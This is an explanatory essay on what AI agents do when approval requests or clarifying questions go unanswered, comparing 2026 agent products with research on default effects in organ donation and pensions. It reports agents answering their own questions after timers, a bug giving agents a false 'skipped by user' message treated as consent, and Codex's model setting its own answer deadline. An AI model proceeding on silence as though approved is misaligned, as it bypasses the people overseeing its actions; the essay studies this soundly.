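# Default effects and unanswered AI approval requests: proceeding or halting on silence

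## What happens when an AI agent asks for approval and nobody answers?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages and operating other software. Many developers require a person to approve the riskier actions. The agent pauses, shows the person what it is about to do and waits for a yes or a no. The person may not answer because they are asleep, in a meeting or busy with other agents, so the system needs a rule for whether the agent then goes ahead or stops.

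A rule for what an agent does when nobody answers is a default, meaning the outcome that follows when nobody makes a choice. Researchers have studied defaults for decades in organ donation, pension saving and other fields, because people tend to end up with the default option. It is less clear whether those findings apply when an agent asks for approval and the person stays silent. No published experiment appears to vary what an agent does when its request times out and then measure how people respond. The evidence has to come from related cases and from the agent products themselves, which differ a good deal.

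### From the pause to the outcome

*Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example program that the software company Temporal last updated on 21 October 2026, shows how an agent comes to ask for approval. A user tells the agent to delete all test data from the production database. A language model analyses the instruction and proposes an action. If the program classes the action as harmless, it runs the action immediately without telling anyone. It classes deletion as risky, so it stops and creates an approval request, a message asking a person to allow a specific action before the agent takes it.

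The program then notifies the person who must decide. The example does this with a few lines of text in a terminal window, but Temporal suggests email or Slack for real use. The program waits for a decision or the end of a timer. A decision counts only if it carries the identifier of the pending request, so a late approval of an earlier request cannot authorize this one. The program runs the action if the person approves it and cancels it if the person rejects it. If five minutes pass without a decision, the program finishes with a timeout result and the deletion never happens. A developer can change the five-minute limit to hours or days, or remove it, and the program uses no computing power while it waits.

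When the timer ends, the program cannot determine why nobody has answered. The notification may have gone to a window nobody had open, or the person may have read it and still be checking the database. Some vendors have tried to make requests harder to miss. The changelog of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs mainly in a terminal, lists notifications for background sessions that need input (1 July) and a clock that shows how long a blocked session has waited (11 July), though neither feature helps when the person has seen the request and is still deciding (Anthropic, 2026).

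A system's *timeout default* is what it does when a request has gone unanswered for a set time. The two basic rules are *proceed-by-default*, where the action goes ahead unless a person objects in time, and *halt-by-default*, where it goes ahead only if a person approves it.

A system can halt by cancelling the request or by waiting for an answer. Cancelling, as Temporal's example does, lets the agent finish or try something else, but a person who comes back after six minutes has to start the task again. Waiting keeps the request open, so the person can still approve it later. Until then, everything that depends on the answer stops, perhaps all night, and by morning the files or database may have changed so that the action is no longer appropriate.

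Claude Code has used both approaches, waiting and automatic denial. Until 22 June 2026, its background subagents, which are helper agents started by a main agent, could not ask the user for permission, and the software denied their requests automatically. Since then, according to Anthropic, the prompts have appeared in the user's main session. On 6 November, the company added an optional setting that denies any action that would have to wait for permission and lets the agent continue with the rest of its work.

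A sample program for Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, repeats an approval request if the user doesn't answer. It grew out of a live coding session on 10 September 2026, when an audience member asked what happens if the user never responds. In the sample, an agent tries to place a simulated order for ten Microsoft shares, and the user has five seconds to type yes or no. If the user types no, the program denies the order immediately. If the user doesn't answer, it treats the silence as a denial after five attempts. The denial then covers any further requests the agent makes under the same instruction. Without that rule, an agent could keep asking until the person gave in.

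### Permission and information

Agents also stop to ask *clarifying questions*, which request information or a preference rather than permission, such as which of two libraries to use or whether a report should cover last year. Anthropic's guide for developers distinguishes these questions from Claude's requests for approval to use a tool. The same piece of the developer's code receives both and has to check the tool's name to tell them apart.

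When nobody answers an approval request, the obvious conservative choice is to treat the silence as a no. Clarifying questions have no equivalent, because if the system cancels the question, the agent still lacks the information and must either guess or abandon the task. This is probably why developers who would never let an agent delete a database without an answer have been willing to let it pick a library without one. For questions, proceeding on silence means continuing without the answer.

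Clarifying questions and approval requests overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose the agent asks whether to deploy to the staging server or to production. The question is phrased as one about preference, but the answer "production" authorises a deployment. Settings can also blur the distinction. Claude Code users can switch off permission prompts or list commands that need no approval, and a clarifying question may then be the only point at which the agent stops. The two kinds of request can also share a message channel. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes how the company's programming agent, Codex, communicates with other software. Ordinary commands have their own approval messages, but connected apps can request approval through the same mechanism that carries questions, with "Accept", "Decline" and "Cancel" as the options. A timer on that mechanism could therefore determine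 whether an action is permitted.

### Three defaults in one dialog

Talk about "the default" in these products easily runs together three separate things.

The first is the *preselected option*, the answer already highlighted when a dialog opens. It takes effect only when someone presses Enter without moving the cursor. In one Claude Code release, Anthropic made refusal the preselected option in a prompt about paying for extra usage. This changes what happens when a user answers hastily, but not when nobody is there to answer.

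The timeout default determines what happens when the user doesn't answer before time runs out. The system can select whichever option is highlighted, keep waiting, cancel, or tell the model to work out an answer itself.

The *shipped setting* is the timeout default or permission mode that a product has before anyone changes it. A program may contain code for both waiting and continuing, and the shipped setting determines which a new user gets. It can also determine whether the program asks for approval at all. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a mode, now standard on several plans, in which a classifier checks actions instead of prompting the user.

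These can differ. A dialog may highlight "yes" while its timeout default is to wait, and a product may ship set to wait but let users choose to have it continue, as Claude Code did after the first week of July 2026.

### Claude Code in July 2026

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets the model ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task. The tool used to wait for an answer, but in version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July, it stopped waiting after 60 seconds. The developer Olaf Alders traced the change through the program's code in a blog post of 17 July, which nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises. The dialog looked like any other until a countdown appeared for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered only some parts of a question before stepping away, the software submitted the unfinished answer and the model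 filled in the rest.

Thariq, the Claude Code team member who maintains the tool and made the change, later explained why on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that users had told him the questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that colleagues had responded well to the change. He also wrote that it should have been optional and listed in the changelog.

On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, opened issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Within an hour, someone in the thread found an undocumented environment variable that changes the timer. The issue drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments, by nocode.tech's count. Anthropic released version 2.1.200 on 3 July. According to the release note, question dialogs no longer continue by default, and users can opt into an idle timeout. The new setting can be 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or "never", which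 is the default. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, reports that the software reads the setting only from a user's personal configuration, so nobody can switch on continuation for a colleague by committing a file to a shared project.

Complaints continued for a while. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), dated 9 July, a programmer describes how the agent answered its own question three times in one session while he was still considering the options. Version 2.1.200 waits by default, so he was most likely using an older version.

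Reports differ on whether the agent took the highlighted option or used its own judgement when the minute was up, and neither Thariq's comment nor Anthropic's release note settles this. The best evidence for version 2.1.198 is the text that Alders found in the program and nocode.tech reproduces. It told the model that the user might be away and to "proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far", not to take a preselected answer. For the optional timer in 2.1.200, Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates*, reports that the software takes whichever option the user currently has selected, or none if nothing is selected, and does not fall back on the option marked "Recommended". Tsukuboshi writes more loosely of the "pre-selected" option. The accounts are consistent if the timer passes on whatever the user had chosen so far and leaves the rest to the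 model, which would also explain the half-finished answers. This is an inference, though, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour between the two versions.

Permission prompts were almost certainly exempt from the timer. Thariq and the release note both describe a change to AskUserQuestion alone, and Anthropic's developer guide treats tool approval as a separate case. The explicit statement that neither permission prompts nor plan approvals had a timer comes from Alders's reading of the code. So the phrase "auto-approved actions" in nocode.tech's headline is an overstatement. The agent answered its own clarifying questions, but approval requests still waited for a person.

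Much of the anger was nevertheless about safety, because the line between questions and permission requests was blurred. nocode.tech points out that the exemption did not help users who had switched permission prompts off, for whom the question was the last safety gate. Thariq partly conceded this, writing that he had not meant the tool as a safety gate but recognised that it had become one for some users.

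Others in the same discussion thought a sensible user would never rely on Claude stopping to ask. They argued that whether it stops is up to the model, and that real limits on an agent have to come from outside it, such as a sandbox that keeps it away from other files. This is a good argument about security, but it is less relevant to the user who had deliberately built pauses into his workflow, or the one who turned to a second monitor to look up the answer and turned back to find that the agent had moved on.

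The argument for continuing was practical, and even some critics accepted it. People had left a session running for hours and come home to find it stuck on a question from the first few minutes. One commenter argued that current models are good enough to choose for themselves, and that the user can correct them afterwards. Another wanted the feature, but with a permanent exception for deletions and other irreversible steps. A third proposed sorting the tool's questions into authorisation, missing information and preference, each with its own timeout rule.

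Thariq's account gives no figures on how many questions people answered before and after the change, and the thumbs-up count includes only users who cared enough to click. The episode does show that the same code can ship with opposite settings within three days, and that users who encountered the new rule without warning thought it was a malfunction.

### How other products treat silence

Codex has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a troubleshooting guide from the software vendor Aident, traces it to an optional field, autoResolutionMs, on the tool that asks the user a question. When the field is present, the program showing the question may resolve it after the stated interval. Users in Codex's Plan mode saw a 60-second countdown, after which Codex selected an answer. The model fills in the field when it writes the question, so the agent asking also sets how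 long the person has to answer. As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn this off. Mercer recommends a standing instruction to the model to leave the field out and, because the model may not follow it, a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the user.

What an agent does after an unanswered question can depend heavily on what it is told about the silence. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a June 2026 bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user described leaving questions untouched, with a half-typed answer, and with an option selected but not confirmed. In all three cases the questions timed out and the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", although the user had not skipped any. Cursor's staff replied that they had already removed the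 automatic skip and that the panel should now wait as long as necessary, but the user still saw the automatic skip in the build that was supposed to contain the fix.

A further report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes delays of 44 seconds to about three hours. Its main concern is that the false message is identical to the one a real skip produces, so agents treat it as consent. This is a worse fault than a short timer. An agent that knows nobody answered can at least choose the most cautious course or mention the gap in its report, but an agent given a false record of a human decision has no reason to do either.

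The manual page *ask user* describes a more transparent version of the same rule for another agent, OpenClaw. Questions expire after 15 minutes unless the agent sets a different limit, between 30 seconds and an hour. The question tool then returns the status "no_answer", and the agent continues on its best judgement.

| Product | Type of request | Result of silence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198 | Clarifying question | Agent continues on its own judgement after 60 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
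| Claude Code 2.1.200 | Clarifying question | Agent waits; the user can opt into continuing | 3 July 2026 |
| Codex, Plan mode | Clarifying question | Codex selects an answer after 60 seconds if the timer field is present | 31 July 2026 |
| Cursor 3.7.40 | Clarifying question | Agent receives a message that the user skipped the question, and continues | June 2026 |
| Temporal's example | Approval request | Program cancels the action after 5 minutes | 21 October 2026 |
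| Microsoft Agent Framework sample | Approval request | Program denies the action after five unanswered prompts of 5 seconds | September 2026 |

Every system in the table that proceeds without an answer does so after a clarifying question, and both systems that handle approval requests halt. Those two are example programs, which are thin evidence about the industry, particularly since they were written to teach good practice. Still, none of the systems in the table treats silence as permission for an action the agent had asked to take. They proceed by default only indirectly, when a clarifying question serves as a request for permission and the agent continues without an answer.

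### The default effect

The *default effect* is the increase in how often an outcome occurs when it is what happens if nobody chooses. For approval requests, part of the effect is arithmetic. Let r be the response rate, the share of requests that a person answers before the timeout, and let a be the share of those answers that are approvals. Under halt-by-default, the agent carries out a share r × a of its proposed actions. Under proceed-by-default, the share is r × a + (1 − r), because every unanswered request also goes through. In a hypothetical case where a person answers 70 per cent of requests and approves 90 per cent of those, the agent carries out 63 per cent of its proposed actions under halt-by-default and 93 per cent under proceed-by-default. The gap between the two results always equals the share of requests that nobody answered.

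The calculation assumes that people behave the same way under both rules, but there is little reason to expect that. If they know that silence counts as approval, they can approve by doing nothing, so r may fall, and the answers that still arrive will be mostly refusals. When they know that silence halts the work, they have a reason to answer, but also a reason to say yes quickly so the agent can continue. The rule may therefore change how many requests people look at and how carefully they look, as well as what happens to the requests they miss. If the one person who would have refused a harmful action is away, proceeding lets the action through, whereas halting only delays the work.

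## How large are default effects in organ donation, pensions and elsewhere?

A default settles the requests people miss, and studies of other decisions show that it can also change the answers of people who do respond. The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Under an *opt-in* law, people become donors after death only if they agreed to it while alive. Under an *opt-out* law, also called presumed consent, the state treats them as willing unless they objected. Opt-in is a form of halt-by-default and opt-out a form of proceed-by-default, although people have a lifetime to answer instead of five minutes.

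### Recorded consent

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared "effective consent rates" in eleven European countries. They counted registered donors in opt-in countries and everyone who had not registered an objection in opt-out countries.

| Country | Rule | Effective consent rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Opt-in | 4.25 |
| Germany | Opt-in | 12 |
| United Kingdom | Opt-in | 17.17 |
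| Netherlands | Opt-in | 27.5 |
| Sweden | Opt-out | 85.9 |
| Belgium | Opt-out | 98 |
| Poland | Opt-out | 99.5 |
| Portugal | Opt-out | 99.64 |
| France | Opt-out | 99.91 |
| Hungary | Opt-out | 99.97 |
| Austria | Opt-out | 99.98 |

Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, put average effective consent rates at about 15 per cent in the opt-in countries and 98 per cent in the opt-out countries. Persuasion did little to close the gap. The Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, opened a national register in 1998 and sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its effective consent rate did not change.

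Part of the difference comes from how each country counts people who haven't made a choice. Someone who has never thought about donation counts as unwilling in Germany and as willing in Austria. If nobody in either country had ever filled in a form, the rates would be 0 and 100 per cent, whatever people wanted. The same arithmetic applies to unanswered approval requests, and donation is a case with a very low response rate.

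Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment avoids this problem, because everyone in it answered. They asked 161 people whether they would be donors, using three versions of the question. In the opt-in version, people were told to imagine that they had just moved to a state where the default was not to be a donor, and they could confirm or change that status. The opt-out version was identical except that the default was to be a donor. The third version had no default and required a choice. In the opt-in version 42 per cent chose to be donors, compared with 82 per cent in the opt-out version and 79 per cent with no default. Changing the status took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the difference.

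The opt-out and no-default results did not differ significantly. Most participants were apparently willing to donate when asked without a default, and a default of not donating kept many from agreeing. The 40-point difference is a rough figure because the sample was small and the move was hypothetical. It is also better evidence about preselected options than about timeout defaults, since every participant saw the question and answered it.

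### From consent to donation

Recorded consent does not always lead to a donation, so Johnson and Goldstein also analysed the number of deceased donors in each country from 1991 to 2001, controlling for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out. This 16.3 per cent increase is much smaller than the more than sixfold difference in recorded consent, which people who cite the study usually remember.

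Comparisons between countries can mislead because a country with an opt-out law may also have better hospitals or a different attitude to death. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives?*. They described presumed consent as one factor among many and urged policymakers to invest in organ procurement infrastructure as well. Later researchers have followed countries that changed their law, which controls for differences between countries that stay constant over time.

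Dallacker and colleagues found 39 countries with presumed consent but could use only five: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had switched before reliable records began, and in some, doctors had already presumed consent before the law changed. For the five, they estimated how the odds of donation changed over time and whether they shifted when the law did. The odds rose by about 2.7 per cent a year regardless of the law. The switch was associated with a 1.67 per cent fall in the odds, and under the model there was a 95 per cent probability that the true change lay between a 6.58 per cent fall and a 3.51 per cent rise. The data favoured a model with no policy effect over one with it by a factor of about 160. If the public needed time to get used to the law, one would expect donations to start growing faster after the switch, but they did not.

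That interval is probably too narrow. In the model, yearly donor counts vary only by chance around a steady trend, apart from the pandemic, but real counts also change when a hospital programme opens or closes.

In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021, among them Argentina, Wales, England and the Netherlands, with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in the switching countries to remove any trend common to both. The estimated effect was an increase of 1.21 deceased donors per million, or 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.70 to a gain of 3.12 per million, roughly −4 to +18 per cent, and so includes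 Johnson and Goldstein's 16 per cent.

At least one researcher is more optimistic. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* uses 21 years of data to compare each country that switched with a synthetic one, a weighted mix of countries whose law stayed the same. It estimates that the reform substantially raised donation rates in Argentina and Wales. Both countries also appear in the two studies that found no significant average effect, so the disagreement is partly about what would have happened under the old law, which nobody can observe. A small average gain with larger gains in a few places would fit all three results fairly well.

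Güntürkün and colleagues also counted living donors, such as people who give a kidney to a relative or a stranger. Their number fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 per cent, after a switch to opt-out, a statistically significant drop. In surveys and experiments, the researchers traced it to a belief that opt-out had already solved the shortage. People who held this belief were less willing to donate to friends or strangers. The estimated change in total donors was a fall of 3.38 per million, with an interval that includes zero. Donor counts are an imperfect measure of transplants, because a deceased donor yields about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys and a living donor only one, though patients do better with a living donor's kidney.

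The most recent figures come from England and the Netherlands, which both switched in 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2025 and left out the first two pandemic years. They calculated an overall consent rate, meaning the share of potential donors for whom somebody's consent was in place at the end of the process. In England it fell from 37.0 to 35.6 per cent, a small but statistically significant drop. In the Netherlands it rose from 33.8 to 35.8 per cent, which was not significant. (The paper's summary table has the Dutch rows the wrong way round, but its annual counts make the order clear.)

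The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The Netherlands reached a record 360 donors in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues do not credit the law alone, because donation after euthanasia had grown and new preservation methods had made more organs usable.

### Families and hospitals

An opt-out law affects one step in the long process of organ donation. In 2025, according to Jansen and colleagues, English hospitals audited 27,865 deaths in intensive care and emergency departments and identified 5,714 potential donors. Screening then rules out about a third of eligible donors on medical grounds before anyone speaks to the family. Changing the default cannot affect how many people die in intensive care, whether staff recognise a potential donor or whether a surgical team is free.

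Spain has an opt-out law and the highest organ donation rate in the world, but donation only began to rise ten years after the law was adopted in 1979. Dallacker and colleagues connect this delay with the later creation of a transplant coordination network and training programmes. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* reports that England now has a similar legal framework but still falls well short of Spain's 46.7 donors per million in 2022. The article lists intensive-care capacity, public awareness and transplant services among the likely reasons, but says their relative importance is unclear.

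Families affect donation even more directly, because in practice they can refuse it. Under English law, relatives no longer decide. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, explain that the act requires relatives to support the dead person's decision, and that hospitals still depend on them for medical and biographical information. In recent years, more than half of English families have declined when the dead person had registered nothing and was deemed to have consented. Dutch families decline in more than half of the equivalent cases, which the Dutch register labels "No objection".

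Dallacker and colleagues offer an explanation from experimental psychology. People read consent by default as a weaker and more ambiguous sign of someone's wishes than an explicit yes, because a person who did nothing may have agreed, disagreed but not filled in the form, or never known about the law. Opt-out therefore adds potential donors whose consent rests on silence, which is the kind of consent families trust least. And if hospitals honour every preference that the dead person or the relatives have expressed, the default matters only where nobody has expressed one. Dallacker and colleagues cite a scenario analysis in which changing the default alone would raise organ recovery by between 0 and 5 per cent.

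In the Dutch reform, the government asked every adult to register a choice and recorded those who didn't reply as having no objection. Among potential donors with a known status, the share registered as a firm "no" rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2025. This fits the expectation that refusals make up a larger share of answers under proceed-by-default. However, the government changed the default and asked everyone at the same time, so the figures cannot separate refusals caused by the new default from those caused by the request to register.

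Whether England's opt-out law has reduced family consent is disputed. *Evaluation of opt out legislation in England* (2023), from NHSBT, the body that runs organ donation there, reports a consent rate of 61 per cent, while planners had expected 78 per cent. After adjustment for other known influences, consent was 29 per cent less likely than before the law. A separate evaluation for the government, which Jansen and colleagues summarise, concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the decline. They point instead to falling trust in the health service, which 70 per cent of people rated good in 2020 and more than 60 per cent have rated bad since October 2022. The law took effect during the first lockdown, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the pandemic's.

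### Automatic enrolment in retirement plans

Retirement saving offers cleaner evidence than organ donation, because employers record what each person contributes and no relative has to agree. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The power of suggestion*, studied a large American company's 401(k) plan, a workplace account in which employees save part of their pay for retirement. At first, employees had to sign up to join, but the company later began enrolling new employees immediately unless they opted out. The plan's economic terms did not change, so differences between employees hired before and after the switch come mostly from the default.

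Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to *Savings in America*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where Madrian taught. Many of these employees also kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had selected, a combination few earlier employees had picked. This suggests that the default did more than spare people paperwork, since otherwise they would have joined and then chosen much the same rates and funds as their predecessors. Chicago Booth notes that employees who stay at the default rate often miss part of the matching contribution that their employer would have paid. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

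Without automatic enrolment, people still sign up, but later. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reproduces a chart from a later study in which about 25 per cent of employees without automatic enrolment had joined after one month, 55 per cent after two months and 80 per cent after 20 months. The measured default effect is therefore much larger in the first month than in the second year.

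In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, for new employees only. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. To account for differences in job length and market returns, they converted each person's savings into an *equivalent constant contribution rate*. This is the fixed share of salary that would have produced the same balance by the end of the job, assuming a 5 per cent annual return, no employer contributions and no withdrawals.

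Each month, the researchers increase the previous balance by a factor of 1.05^(1/12) and add c × (1 + m × v) / 12, where c is the employee's contribution rate, m is the employer's matching rate and v is the share of the match that the employee can keep after leaving the job. When the employee leaves, they subtract an estimate of what people with similar balances withdraw in cash. They then calculate the constant rate that would have produced the same final balance.

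A simple extrapolation from the first year, as readers of earlier research might have made, gives an average effect of 2.6 per cent of income. With everything included, the effect is 0.6 per cent, which is 77 per cent lower. For the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the first-year extrapolation gives 2.0 per cent of income before controls for differences between the groups. Using actual contributions over a longer period, and subtracting employer contributions that workers forfeited by leaving too soon, lowers this to about 1.5 per cent. Subtracting the money workers withdrew when they left lowers it to 0.7 per cent.

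One of these firms, Firm A, had a default contribution of 2 per cent of salary. In the fourth month, the share of employees who contributed anything was 72 percentage points higher under automatic enrolment. But total contributions, including the employer's, were higher by only 1.6 per cent of income, because the default contribution was small. About a fifth of the new employees had also left before the default could apply to them.

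Employees without automatic enrolment then caught up by raising their contributions faster than the automatically enrolled. At firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their rate at least twice since the fourth month. At Firm D, which had the highest default of the four at 5 per cent, the default seems to have led some people to contribute less than they would have chosen themselves.

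Job changes caused much of the remaining loss. Between 43 and 90 per cent of new employees at the nine firms left within five years, and people cashed out 42 per cent of balances when they left. At the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque. Nearly all the money in these small accounts left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the average share of savings cashed out was about 9 percentage points higher among the employees it covered.

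Recorded decisions also overstate how many employees end up with automatic yearly increases in their pension contributions. Earlier researchers reported that 85 per cent of employees accepted these increases when they were the default, but in every plan except one they could only see whether people had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions went up and found that, in 21 plans, 43 per cent of employees had the increase on the first date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third.

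Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people who change jobs join employers with the same kind of plan and behave as they did before. Acceptance of yearly increases is also higher elsewhere, at around 60 per cent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When Choi and colleagues assumed those higher rates, the effect was 0.9 per cent of income for increases alone and 1.1 per cent for increases combined with automatic enrolment. These are real gains from a cheap policy, but they are much smaller than participation rates had led people to hope.

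### The average across studies

Researchers may have made organ donation and pensions the famous cases because the effects there were large. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, therefore pooled every study they could find that directly compared opt-in with opt-out. Across 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in all, they estimated an average effect of d = 0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

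The statistic d, or Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If people's donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.68 would mean that the average person in the opt-out group gave more than about 75 per cent of people in the opt-in group did. Many of the studies measured a yes-or-no choice, for which the researchers used an arcsine transformation. The usual formula is d = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the option under opt-out and opt-in. By this formula, a d of 0.68 could be a rise from 33 to 67 per cent or from 5 to 29 per cent, and Johnson and Goldstein's experiment has a d of about 0.86. Across the 38 yes-or-no results, opt-out raised the share choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points.

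Effects varied widely around the 27-point average, so planners cannot assume that a new default will have an effect of that size. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people ended up with the option when it was the default. The researchers estimated that about 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones.

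*Publication bias* could also distort the average. If journals prefer striking results, the published average will exceed the true one. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the lopsided pattern that missing studies would leave and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Filling the apparent gaps raised the estimate to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. The higher estimate is also hard to take at face value because the effect was already large before the correction.

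In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. Their paper, *The effectiveness of nudging*, covered reminders, labels and commitments as well as defaults, and reported an average d of 0.43. Effects were larger for interventions that change the structure of a choice, as defaults do. The same year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work. Their corrected estimate was 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero.

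In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi and colleagues objected to asking about the average effect of nudges at all. An average over a reminder to pay a fine, a smaller plate and an automatic pension does not describe any of them. When effects vary this much, the average can be near zero even if some interventions work well. Researchers would learn more by studying which interventions work, which do nothing and which backfire. Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges might work, even though their analysis did not support an average effect.

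This objection applies to both estimates. The 0.04 figure is not grounds for dismissing defaults, since most of the pooled interventions were of other kinds. But the 0.68 figure is also weaker evidence, because it averages over decisions as different as buying a product and donating an organ. Other evidence on publication bias has little bearing on defaults. DellaVigna and Linos, cited by Choi and colleagues, found smaller effects in government nudge programmes than in academic journals and attributed 60 to 70 per cent of the difference to publication bias, but their comparison excluded changes of default.

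The pension records protect against this problem better than any statistical correction. Choi and colleagues selected their nine firms by policy design and data quality, and published estimates lower than earlier ones, including some of their own, but enrolment still jumped. Their search may have missed a few firms where the default did very little, because they identified policies partly by looking for sudden jumps in contributions. Still, it is much more certain that defaults have a large effect on enrolment than that any pooled number is right.

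### Why the outcome moves less than the record

A default can change the recorded decision far more than the final outcome. It immediately changes an entry in a donor register or an enrolment file, but families may then refuse donation, hospitals may lack capacity, and employees may change jobs or spend the money. People who weren't enrolled by default can also reach the same result in other ways, as employees did when they signed up later. The effect on the outcome shrinks as more steps separate it from the recorded decision and more people can intervene.

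None of these studies involved people who missed a request because they were in a meeting or had only minutes to answer, so their percentages do not predict how often people will respond to an AI agent's requests or approve them. An agent's default can also take effect very quickly. If an agent may delete a database after five minutes of silence, the deletion follows at once, with no relative to consult and no second year in which behaviour evens out. The recorded decision and the outcome are then almost the same. They can differ when the agent proposes a change to a program and a colleague must review it before it reaches users. That colleague might, like Dutch and English families, be more likely to refuse if they know that the first approval was only silence.

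## Why do people leave defaults alone, and does that carry over to a timeout?

The reasons people stay with a default may apply to an agent's timeout even where the percentages do not. Researchers have proposed four main reasons. Changing a default takes effort. People may intend to change it but keep putting it off. They may take the default as advice from whoever set it, or see it as the status quo, so that any change feels like giving something up.

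If effort is the main reason people leave defaults alone, an approval request that people can answer with one key should get far more answers. If people read the default as advice, it matters who chose the timeout rule and whether users trust them.

### What makes some defaults stronger

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested all of the four reasons except postponement in their pooled studies. Two trained coders read each study's design and rated how likely the default was to seem like a recommendation, to be easier to keep than to change, and to look like the status quo. The researchers then checked whether these ratings predicted the size of the default effect.

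Coders rated defaults from 0 to 2 for recommendation, and each extra point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. Defaults that looked like the status quo had effects larger by 0.31. Both increases are substantial compared with the average of 0.68, but the evidence for them is fragile. The p-values were 0.038 and 0.044, and the second rose to 0.081 when the researchers allowed for several results coming from the same study. The coders were also guessing what participants had thought, since researchers had asked them in only a few of the original studies.

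The ease of switching made no measurable difference to the default effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary it, as when Chile, which once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, later required a notarised statement.

Advice works differently when an agent is asking, because proposing an action already recommends it. This recommendation agrees with a default of proceeding but conflicts with a default of halting. For example, an agent may propose deleting a database when the system will leave it alone unless somebody approves. The timeout rule may also act as advice. A user whose product ships with a 60-second timer might reasonably conclude that the vendor thinks a missed request does little harm.

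It is also unclear which outcome counts as the status quo. Halting leaves the database as it was, but someone who has watched an agent work for an hour may see the running job as the status quo.

### A savings account in Afghanistan

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (2018), Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani tried to separate the causes in a field experiment. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which offered 949 of its employees a savings account linked to their salary. The researchers randomly assigned each employee an initial contribution of 0 or 5 per cent of pay and an employer match of 0, 25 or 50 per cent on whatever the employee saved over six months.

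After two months, 28 per cent of those who started at 0 were contributing, compared with 68 per cent of those who started at 5. Among employees with no match, who had little financial reason to use the account, the figures were 1 and 48 per cent. The default raised participation by about as much as a 50 per cent match did.

The default was hard to mistake for advice because staff explained in a compulsory training session that a lottery had set everyone's rate. Only six employees deliberately moved to 5 per cent, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10. When the researchers asked 428 employees why they had or had not changed their rate, nobody mentioned the employer's wishes. So a default can have a large effect without looking like a recommendation, even if looking like one makes it stronger in other settings.

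Paperwork was not much of an obstacle either, since employees could change their rate by visiting, calling, emailing or texting the human resources department. They also knew about the account, because they got a text message each payday saying how much had gone into it. When the researchers sent 224 employees an extra reminder with their current rate and the number to call, six changed their rate.

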